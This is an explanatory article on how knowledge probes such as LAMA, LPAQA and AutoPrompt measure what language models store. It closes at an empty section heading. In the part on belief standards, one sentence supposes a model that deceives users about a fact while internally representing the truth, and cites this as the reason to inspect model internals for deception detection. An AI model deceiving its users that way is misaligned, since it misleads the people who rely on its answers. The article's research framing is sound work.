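# Can probes reveal what language models know, and how should a knowledge probe be built?

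## What a knowledge probe is and what counts as knowing

A knowledge probe is a test that aims to find out which facts a language model has stored. A language model is a program that learns to predict words by training on large amounts of text, and in the process it picks up facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can't look these facts up directly in the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, so they have to infer which facts are stored there. With a prompt probe, researchers have the model complete a sentence or answer a question, and they score the output. A classifier probe uses numbers that the model computes internally instead of its output. Researchers train a small separate program on these numbers and check whether it can predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

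Both methods can produce false positives and false negatives. A model may complete a sentence correctly by guessing a common answer, or miss a fact that it would have produced if the prompt had been worded differently. A classifier may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. How much these errors matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, and "know" can mean several quite different things.

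### How a model arrives at a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given the prompt "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

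Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first brings in information from other tokens (a step called attention) and then puts the result through a small neural network. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the hidden state as a running sum:

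hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + network output

Because each layer adds to the sum, information from early layers can persist into later ones. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last hidden state *h* by a learned matrix *W* and adds a learned vector *b*. That gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

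*p*(next token) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the final values are positive and add up to one.

A left-to-right model, the kind behind ChatGPT, predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT, a 2018 model used in much of the early research on knowledge probes, is a masked model. It is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The difference matters for probing. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", BERT can use the word "position" to infer that the gap calls for a role in a team. A left-to-right model gets only "Patrick Oboya plays in" and might reasonably continue with the name of a city.

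### How a classifier reads a hidden state

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, runs them through the language model and saves the hidden states from one layer. A second, much smaller model then learns to predict the label from the hidden state alone, while the language model stays unchanged.

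The simplest choice for the second model is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 1), the weights are (1, −2) and the constant is 0, the total is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 1, so the output is "true". Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The classifier receives only the hidden state, not the sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

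This calculation has the same form as the model's own output step, *Wh* + *b*. The model learned *W* in training and uses it to produce its answers, but the researcher fits the classifier's weights afterwards, and nothing in the model need depend on them. High accuracy therefore shows that a property is decodable, which means a classifier can recover it from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed the model did. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form that this classifier cannot read.

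### LAMA

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of treating a language model as a store of facts that one can query. Its benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), starts from facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The paper defines a model as knowing a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___."

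The largest part of LAMA uses 41 relations from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, with at most 1,000 facts for each. The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation and inserted the subject of each fact into it. Smaller parts cover births and deaths and common sense, and another consists of 305 questions rewritten as sentences with a gap. Every answer is a single token, which the model ranks against about 21,000 candidates. The main score is precision at one, the share of facts for which the right answer ranks first.

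On the Wikidata facts, the larger version of BERT scored 32.3%. The researchers also built a knowledge base with relation-extraction software, which they gave sentences known to express the facts and generous help in matching names. It scored 33.8%. BERT's score was striking at the time for a model that nobody had trained to store facts, but it is less impressive next to the researchers' baseline, which ignores the subject and always gives the most frequent answer for the relation, using frequencies from the test data itself.

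| Type of relation | Facts | Most frequent answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (e.g. capital of) | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

BERT's large lead comes from two one-to-one relations that together contain fewer than a thousand facts. On many-to-many relations, it barely beats a method that uses no information about the subject. The score alone cannot rule out that BERT was guessing, but it does not prove it either, since BERT may have got different facts right from that method.

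In building LAMA, Petroni and colleagues explicitly assumed that models that rank the right token higher have more factual knowledge. Some of their examples show how rough this measure is. Asked for the political party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the spelling in the answer key, fifth, which counts as a failure. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first but gave the correct answer, Florence, almost the same probability. The right answer was among the top ten about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues also warned that a correct answer may not be "for the right reasons", because BERT could have learned which names tend to occur together without extracting any fact from the sentences. They found that other templates sometimes worked better, so they called their score a lower bound on what a model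 knows. Jiang and colleagues took this argument further in 2020 by searching for better prompts.

BERT's scores are out of date, but the design is still used. In *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets for testing factual knowledge in language models and named LAMA the most prominent one for general knowledge. Some newer datasets use ordinary questions, such as "Where was Dante born?", instead of sentences with a gap.

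### Four claims about one fact

Suppose a probe gives a positive result for Dante and Florence, and a researcher reports that the model knows where Dante was born. That claim could mean any of four things.

Saying that a model knows a fact could mean that it can produce the fact. For example, given "Dante was born in", the model ranks "Florence" as the most likely next word. LAMA tests only this ability, using one wording of the prompt.

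Saying that a model knows a fact could mean that the fact is decodable from the model's hidden states. To test this, a researcher might gather true and false statements about the birthplaces of many people, train a linear classifier on all of them except those about Dante, and check whether it scores "Dante was born in Florence" above "Dante was born in Venice". If it does, something in the hidden states separates the two statements, which may be their truth or how often the names appear together in print.

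A stronger claim is that the model uses this information. To test this, the researcher has to change the hidden state so that the classifier labels the Florence statement false, then check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Florence". If the model's answers stay the same, the classifier may have found information that no later step uses, which Barez and colleagues point out a hidden state can contain. But the model may also store the fact in more than one place, so unchanged answers don't prove that the information is unused.

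The last claim is that the model's answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. "Dante's birthplace is" and "The city where Dante was born is called" should lead to the same answer as the original prompt. Researchers measure this with paraphrase consistency, the share of pairs of rewordings for which the model gives the same answer. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy by itself, since a model that answered "Venice" every time would be perfectly consistent and wrong.

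Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A model may produce a fact, but not stably across different wordings. For example, it may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A fact may also be decodable even when the model gives the wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues study that gap and define knowledge as the share of comparisons in which a correct answer scores above a wrong one.

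### Five definitions of knowledge

Which of these claims amounts to knowing is partly a philosophical question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophers' definitions of knowledge for language models. In their scheme, a model believes a statement *p* if it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives. The table adds which of the four claims each definition requires.

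| Definition | What a model needs in order to know *p* | Claims required |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | *p* is true; the model believes *p* and everything that follows from *p*, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Production; stability, extended to everything *p* implies |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | *p* is true; the model believes it; there is a rationale or source for the belief | Production; also use, if the rationale must be the real basis of the answer |
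| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Production alone, if the bank is whatever the model outputs; decodability and use, if it is a separate component |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | *p* is true; the model believes it, and only because it aims at the truth | Production and use |
| Correct prediction (Austin) | The model probably has true beliefs about *p* and about the relevant things that follow from it | Production; stability over relevant implications |

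Fierro and colleagues show with one small test that a model can know a fact under one definition of knowledge but not under another. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and also that platypuses have fur. It then answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are under the true-belief definition. It does know under Austin's definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds for nearly all mammals and so mostly leads to correct predictions. It also meets the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because when asked to explain step by step it gave correct reasons, including that platypuses are unusual mammals.

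The first verdict seems harsh, because many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. Read literally, the definition also requires believing everything that follows from *p*, which no finite mind can do. Fierro and colleagues accept that a tester can only sample the implications. The justification test, by contrast, is too lenient, because a model can give a sound explanation that had no part in producing its answer.

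The virtue definition bears most directly on LAMA. Philosophers developed it partly to deal with beliefs that are true by luck. In a standard example, a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. A model that answers "Florence" for Dante because many people in its training text came from Florence is similarly right by accident, and LAMA marks its answer correct.

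Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people about the definitions, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition had the most support among philosophers (62% agreed) and tied with justified true belief among computer scientists (57% each). Philosophers mostly rejected the definition based on correct predictions, although it is close to what current tests measure. When asked, 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said that language models know things now. Those answers are about the models of 2024, but the preferences between definitions should stay relevant for longer. These preferences suggest that, for most respondents, "knowing" depends partly on how the model reached its answer, which a prompt probe does not measure.

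### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the usual ways of finding out what a person believes work badly for language models. One can offer a person a bet and see which side they take, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks statements as true or false and then relies on those marks when it produces text. They set four standards for such a representation, which it can meet to varying degrees.

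Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because beliefs can explain why the model performs well only if many of them are true. Accuracy alone cannot identify a belief, because on any set of settled facts "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online".

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. A probe should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite values to a statement and its negation. A researcher can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is also too weak. The beliefs of most Westerners,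 for example, could be fairly coherent and still differ from what the model takes to be true.

Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard serves the researcher. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would in some sense still have beliefs, but nobody could decode them in a new subject. A failure of uniformity is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

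The fourth standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. For example, a model asked what to take on a walk in the rain might recommend an umbrella. If it recommends a newspaper instead after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, that is evidence of use. The test is harder for most beliefs, because the effect on the output depends on what else the model is doing.

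Of the four standards, accuracy and uniformity are requirements on decodability, coherence is stability applied to the decoded beliefs, and use corresponds to the claim of the same name. None of the standards requires production, which is the sharpest difference from the definitions that Fierro and colleagues collected. A model that deceived its users about Dante's birthplace could meet all four standards without ever writing "Florence". This possibility is why anyone who wants to detect deception would look inside the model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the standards to argue against basing a claim about belief on a single verbal report.

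### Whether "belief" is the right word

Some philosophers think that words like "know" and "believe" should not be applied to language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because it only predicts sequences. In his view, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowledge of any fact. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues, from the way models learn, that any implicit beliefs they may have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

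Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns that reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans still came to track the truth in some areas because it helped. A model may likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a model could do this. Finding out whether a particular model does requires experiments on decodability and use.

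The dispute is also narrower than it first looks, because Shanahan does not object to saying that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. A researcher can test all four claims about Dante without saying more than that. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he meant to give advice about the use of words, not to make a claim about what models fundamentally are. He writes that the word "belief" fits creatures that can go and check whether a pot is full of water and change what they say afterwards. As systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code and perhaps a body, the need for caution lessens.

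On another view, a system has beliefs if assuming that it has them lets us predict its behaviour well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models by this standard. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

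This is good evidence of stability in capable models, and it weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for examining a model's internals, which was their doubt that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. But it concerns judgements under uncertainty, not the recall of stored facts, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every number and still not call the result belief. They also asked two of the models to write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities was due to which line the model had written. Probing a model that reasons before it answers therefore measures its stored parameters together with one particular line of reasoning.

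## Jiang and colleagues' search for better prompts

LAMA tests each relation with one hand-written template, so a wrong answer may be due to the template rather than the model. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) searched for better templates automatically. They kept LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations and its two BERT models and changed only the prompts. The smaller model's score rose from 31.1% to 39.6%. They released their prompts as the LM Prompt And Query Archive (LPAQA), which later researchers used as a baseline.

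### The lower-bound argument

A model learns a fact from particular sentences. If BERT's training data included "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" but nothing close to "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", it may fail on the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___" and succeed on a different one. Jiang and colleagues therefore agree with Petroni and colleagues that the score from any one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows, and better prompts make that bound tighter.

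The argument needs one more assumption, because some correct answers are lucky:

correct answers = known facts that the prompt brings out + lucky guesses

The score is a lower bound on what the model knows only if lucky guesses are fewer than the known facts that the prompt misses. Jiang and colleagues searched for better prompts to reduce the number of missed facts. Such a search can also increase the number of lucky guesses, because it can select prompts that favor common answers.

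Tests of multilingual models give the argument some independent support. *X-FACTR* (2020) tested such models with hand-made prompts in 23 languages, and almost half of the facts that the models recalled were recalled in only one language. Testing in a single language would have missed many of these facts, although some may have been lucky guesses. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found that newer models often recall a fact in the language associated with it but not in others, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) still lists this as a problem for state-of-the-art models.

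### Generating candidate prompts

LAMA contains only test facts, so Jiang and colleagues collected a separate training set from Wikidata for comparing prompts. It has about 950 subject-object pairs per relation and no overlap with LAMA. They then generated candidate prompts in two ways.

Jiang and colleagues got some of their prompts by mining Wikipedia. For each training pair, they found sentences that mention both the subject and the object, assuming that many of these sentences express the relation. They then used the words between the two names as a template. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "*x* was born in *y*".

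This fails for a sentence like "The capital of France is Paris", where the important word comes before both names. For such cases they used a dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. The shortest chain of links from "France" to "Paris" runs through "of", "capital" and "is". The template is everything from the leftmost word in the chain to the rightmost, which gives "capital of *x* is *y*". Adding these templates to the simpler kind raised the final system's score on BERT-base from 36.9% to 38.9%.

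Mining also produces useless templates, such as "*x*, *y*". Jiang and colleagues removed templates made up only of punctuation and very common words, as well as those longer than ten words. They kept the 40 most frequent of the rest.

The other way was to paraphrase an existing prompt by translating it into German and back. The translation system produced seven German versions of each prompt and seven English versions of each of those, 49 in all. They ranked these by the probability of the round trip:

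P(German version | original prompt) × P(new English version | German version)

Paraphrasing might turn "*x* shares a border with *y*" into "*x* has a common border with *y*" or "*x* adjoins *y*". Paraphrases stay close to the original meaning, while mined prompts vary more and are noisier.

### Choosing and combining prompts

Given a subject *x* and a template *t*, the model's answer is the word with the highest probability in the gap:

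*ŷ* = the word *y* that maximises P(*y* | *x*, *t*)

The accuracy of a template is the share of training pairs for which this answer is correct:

A(*t*) = (number of training pairs with *ŷ* = *y*) / (number of training pairs)

The simplest method is to take the template with the highest accuracy for each relation and use only that one on the test. But a model may have met different facts in different wordings, so Jiang and colleagues also combined several prompts into an ensemble. They took the *K* most accurate templates and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities:

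*s*(*y*) = (1/*K*) × [log P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*y* | *x*, *t*ₖ)]

The word with the highest score *s* is the answer. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A very low probability under one prompt can therefore keep a word from being chosen, even if it is likely under other prompts.

Their best method replaces the equal shares with learned weights:

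*s*(*y*) = *w*₁ log P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁) + … + *w*ₜ log P(*y* | *x*, *t*ₜ)

The weights for each relation are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts them to make the correct answers in the training set as probable as possible, while BERT stays unchanged. One prompt usually gets most of the weight. For the manufacturer of a product, "*y* introduced the *x*" received 0.59, "*y* announced the *x*" 0.29 and "*x* attributed to the *y*" 0.11. This ensemble scored 7 points higher on that relation than the best single prompt.

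Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect of wording with DirectX, Microsoft's software for games and graphics. They asked BERT in three different ways who developed it. The table gives the log probability of two answers, and a value closer to zero means the answer is more likely.

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ (hand-written) | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| ___ released the DirectX (mined) | −1.77 | −3.19 or lower |
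| DirectX is created by ___ (paraphrased) | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Mean | −2.07 | −2.18 or lower |

With the hand-written prompt, BERT answers Intel, so LAMA counts it as not knowing the fact. With the mined prompt, Intel is not among the top five answers, so it scores no higher than the fifth, Sony, at −3.19. The average over all three prompts therefore favours Microsoft.

The result depends on averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. In ordinary probabilities, the hand-written prompt gives Intel 35% and Microsoft 11%. Averaging these directly over the three prompts gives Microsoft 13% and Intel at least 15%, so Intel would still rank first. Jiang and colleagues tried both kinds of average on the full test and found that averaging logarithms worked better. It is less clear than the example suggests whether BERT knows who made DirectX, since "Microsoft" is a good guess for the maker of almost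 any software.

### Results

Jiang and colleagues tested four sets of prompts: mined ones, mined plus hand-written ones, paraphrases of the best mined prompt, and paraphrases of the hand-written one. The table gives the highest score, in per cent, that any of the four sets reached with each method.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, macro | BERT-large, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 22.0 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
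| Hand-written prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| Best single prompt | 34.1 | 39.4 | 22.8 | 28.1 |
| Average of three prompts | 35.9 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned weights | 39.6 | 43.9 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Oracle (any prompt succeeds) | 52.6 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

The first two columns use LAMA's usual score, the share of facts that the model gets right, averaged over relations. A model can raise this score by favouring common answers, such as French in the native-language relation, which is correct for more than half of the people. The macro-averaged score in the last two columns corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaging over answers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people speak French and the other 40 are split evenly among 20 other languages. A method that always answers "French" gets 60% on the usual score but only 1 out of 21, or about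 5%, on the macro-averaged one.

The improvement is smaller in the macro-averaged scores. On BERT-base, switching from the hand-written prompt to the best single prompt adds 3 points to the usual score and nothing to the macro-averaged one. The extra correct answers must have been mostly common ones, with losses on rarer ones. The ensemble with learned weights raises the usual score by 8.5 points and the macro-averaged one by 3.8. Jiang and colleagues point out that they counted every training example equally when fitting the weights, which favours common answers.

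The method also helped little with some kinds of fact. Google-RE, a smaller part of LAMA, covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) reports that the ensemble raised BERT-base's score on it from 9.9% to 10.4% and BERT-large's from 10.5% to 11.3%. For birth dates, only one of the prompts produced any correct answers. If BERT had stored many of these facts in other wordings, dozens of new prompts should have recovered more of them.

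### Where the improvement came from

The largest gain was on religion, where the mined prompt "*x* who converted to *y*" scored 60 points higher than the hand-written "*x* is affiliated with the *y* religion". Adolphs and colleagues found that this was because LAMA's answer key uses nouns, such as "Christianity" and "Islam", while the hand-written prompt takes an adjective, as in "the Christian religion". BERT could fill in the adjective for the right religion every time and still be marked wrong. Citizenship has the same problem, since "*x* is *y* citizen" takes "French" but the key has "France".

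These repairs account for much of the gain from using a single prompt. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) lists BERT-base's score on every relation. When one LPAQA prompt replaces the hand-written one, the score for religion rises from 0.6% to 59.8%, citizenship from 0% to 41.5%, and the position an athlete plays from 0.5% to 23.7%. These three gains add 3.0 points to the average over all 41 relations, which equals its entire rise from 31.1% to 34.1%. Gains and losses on the other 38 relations nearly cancel. The score for "capital of" falls from 73.9% to 59.8%, so a prompt that does best on the training facts can do worse than the hand-written one on the test.

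The lower-bound argument still holds, because the hand-written prompts did miss facts that BERT could produce. But they missed them mainly because a few templates prompted for the wrong kind of word, which is a simpler problem than a fact learned in unusual wording. Some evidence suggests that wording matters too. The mined prompt "*x* is a type of *y*", which is more common English, scored 22.7 points higher than "*x* is a subclass of *y*". Youssef and colleagues likewise suggest that paraphrases may work better when they resemble a model's training text.

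Some changes of a single word also had large effects:

| Relation | Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Position played | "plays **in** *y* position" to "plays **at** *y* position" | 23.2 |
| Country of origin | "was **created** in *y*" to "was **made** in *y*" | 10.8 |
| Country of origin | "**was** created in *y*" to "**is** created in *y*" | 10.0 |

Changing "in" to "at" in a prompt about sport can change a model's score but not the facts in the model, so a LAMA score also reflects how well the prompt suits the model. It is hard to predict which changes in wording will matter. For pairs of prompts, Jiang and colleagues compared how different the wordings were with how often one prompt succeeded on a fact and the other failed, and found a correlation of only 0.25.

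Some of the new prompts hint at the answer. For the relation "position held", the search chose "*x* is elected *y*" over "*x* has the position of *y*", a gain of 7.9 points. Wu, Khan and colleagues object in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) that "elected" rules out jobs such as professor and favours ones such as president. For religion, the second most heavily weighted prompt was "*y* tirthankara *x*". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the prompt strongly hints at that religion.

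### Why the oracle score does not measure knowledge

The highest scores that Jiang and colleagues report are the oracle scores, 52.6% for BERT-base and 56.1% for BERT-large. The oracle counts a fact as correct if at least one of the prompts produces the right answer. By the lower-bound argument, one successful prompt is enough to show that a model knows a fact, so the oracle score may seem to be the best estimate of what BERT knows.

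Nobody can use the oracle without already knowing the answer. If 40 prompts about a person's birthplace produce ten different cities, only someone who knows the right one can say which prompt "worked". Adding prompts also can never lower the score, so lucky guesses accumulate. If a model ignored the person's name and gave a different city for each of 40 prompts, the oracle would credit it with knowing the birthplace of everyone born in any of those cities.

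Jiang and colleagues also tried refining their prompts by replacing one word at a time with the word to which BERT gave the highest probability in that position, given the training facts, but they left this step out of their final method. The oracle score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, while the score of the best single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2% and that of the ensemble with learned weights fell from 38.1% to 37.5%. With the new prompts, more facts had a right answer among the candidates, but it was no easier to tell which answers were right.

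Jiang and colleagues use the oracle only as an upper limit on what any method of choosing among their prompts could achieve. The gap between 39.6% and 52.6% suggests that a better method might exist. BERT might know more than the oracle's score indicates, because a prompt outside the set could bring out further facts, or less, because the score includes correct guesses.

### Using the weights on another model

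Jiang and colleagues learned weights on one model and tested them on another. If the weights only exploited quirks of the first model, they should fail on the second. The table uses the mined and hand-written prompts together. ERNIE is similar to BERT, with added information about people, places and other named things.

| Model tested | Weights learned on the same model | Weights learned on another model |
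|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 39.6% | 40.1% (BERT-large) |
| BERT-large | 43.9% | 42.2% (BERT-base) |
| BERT-base | 39.6% | 39.5% (ERNIE) |
| ERNIE | 43.8% | 40.5% (BERT-base) |

All the borrowed weights beat the hand-written prompts by a wide margin, and BERT-base did slightly better with BERT-large's weights than with its own. This is what we would expect if the chosen prompts were clearer ways to ask. It does not rule out that the weights favour prompts that lead to common answers, because those answers are common whichever model is tested. The three models are also closely related, so the result is weak evidence about models with a different design.

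### AutoPrompt

Mining and paraphrasing produce prompts that a person could have written. Shin and colleagues dropped that restriction in AutoPrompt, where the prompt is the subject followed by five or seven "trigger" words and then the gap for the answer. The trigger words can be any tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and they are the same for every subject in a relation.

Trying every combination of five words would take far too long, so AutoPrompt uses the gradient. For a given trigger position, the gradient is a vector that describes how the log probability of the correct answers would change if the input vector at that position changed slightly. Each word *w* in the vocabulary has its own input vector **e**(*w*), and the program looks for the words that best match the gradient:

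candidates = the *k* words with the highest **e**(*w*) · ∇ log P(*y* | prompt)

The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. This only estimates each word's effect, so the program then runs BERT with each candidate in place, on a different batch of training facts, and keeps the best one. It repeats this many times. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training data, so that the program couldn't write common answers into the prompt.

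AutoPrompt reached 43.3% on BERT-base with a single prompt per relation, compared with 34.1% for LPAQA's best single prompt and 39.6% for its ensemble. AutoPrompt's prompts are mostly nonsense. For the position an athlete plays, one prompt was "*x* ediatric striker ice baseman defensive *y*", which contains some words about sport. For citizenship, it was "*x* m³ badminton pieces internationally representing *y*".

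| Relation | Hand-written | LPAQA, one prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | 0.8% | 16.8% | 55.4% |
| Record label | 9.6% | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| Capital of | 73.9% | 59.8% | 40.2% |

AutoPrompt helped most where the relation is hard to put into a short sentence. Neither search found a better prompt for places of birth, where "was born in" is already the natural wording. The large gain on continents probably arose because the answer in 72% of the examples is Antarctica. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that when the training data are this uneven, their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. They still concluded from the overall score that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

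AutoPrompt's prompts also depend heavily on the model. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of prompt on 15 models from the same period, using a slightly smaller set of LAMA facts. When prompts were searched for separately on each model, AutoPrompt averaged 32.6% and LPAQA's single prompts 28.7%, compared with 22.0% for the hand-written prompts. When all 15 models used the AutoPrompt prompts found on BERT-base, the average fell to 26.9%, the same score as always giving the most frequent answer for each relation. BERT-large still scored 47.0%, but the smallest GPT-2, a left-to-right model, scored 4.7%. Ranking several models with prompts tuned on one of them will therefore underrate the others.

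Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that combining prompts helps regardless of their source. On a retrained version of BERT-base, an ensemble raised AutoPrompt's score from 39.4% to 42.4% and LPAQA's from 35.2% to 39.2%.

### Prompts without words

The search can also work directly on the vectors that BERT takes as input, rather than on words. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, did this with OptiPrompt, which starts from a few vectors and adjusts them in small steps to raise the average log probability of the correct answers in the training set. The final vectors need not correspond to any words. OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on BERT-base.

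Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, combined this idea with an ensemble. They started from LPAQA's mined prompts, adjusted the prompt vectors and ensemble weights together, allowed small changes in BERT's later layers, and reached 50.7%. Starting from random vectors instead of the mined prompts' words still gave 48.1%, so the original wording contributed little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the search succeeds by finding the words in which BERT learned a fact. The gain over LPAQA was 16.6 points in the main test but only 4.1 points when no test answer had appeared in training, which suggests that part of the larger gain came from learning which answers were likely.

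### Examples instead of better wording

A tester can also make a question clearer by giving examples. "Who does Neuer play for?" could refer to a club or a national team, but "Ronaldo plays for Portugal. Neuer plays for ___" makes clear that the answer should be a country. Adolphs and colleagues put ten such examples before each of LAMA's hand-written prompts, choosing examples whose subjects were similar to the one being tested. BERT-large's score rose from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly above the 43.9% of Jiang and colleagues' ensemble. This method also ran BERT only once per fact, instead of once per prompt, and had no weights to learn.

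Examples can give away answers too. Given "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large predicted "farmer". When the example "Nantmor is a village" was added before it, the model correctly predicted "village" with a probability of 76%, but that word was already in the prompt. With an airport as the example instead, it gave "town" 17% and "village" 15%, which is better evidence that BERT had some information about what Rodmarton is. On Google-RE, ten examples lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

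Wu and colleagues took the approach further with newer, left-to-right models. They removed the sentence and gave only pairs, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", with 50 examples for each question. The model has to work out from the pairs that the next item is a birth year. Across four open models and 12 relations, this method retrieved 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for hand-written prompts and 32% for LPAQA's mined prompts. The mined prompts did worse than the hand-written ones, contrary to what the results on BERT would suggest, but Wu and colleagues drew three prompts at random from each set, whereas Jiang and colleagues' method depends on choosing and weighting them. Still, the comparison shows that prompts mined for BERT are not better in general.

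Bare examples did better partly because they show what form the answer should take. Scoring the models on choosing among 100 possible answers removes most of that advantage. When Wu and colleagues did this, the models scored 71% with the hand-written prompts and 78% with the bare examples.

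## Tests of whether a prompt retrieves an answer or supplies it

A new prompt can raise a model's score because it retrieves facts that other prompts miss, or because it makes common answers more likely. Jiang and colleagues searched for better prompts but could not tell these two effects apart, so later researchers ran control experiments. They changed the test facts, deleted the subject from the prompt, or repeated the search on a model with random parameters. Most of these experiments used BERT and closely related models, and only some of the results have a counterpart on newer models.

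### Evenly spread answers

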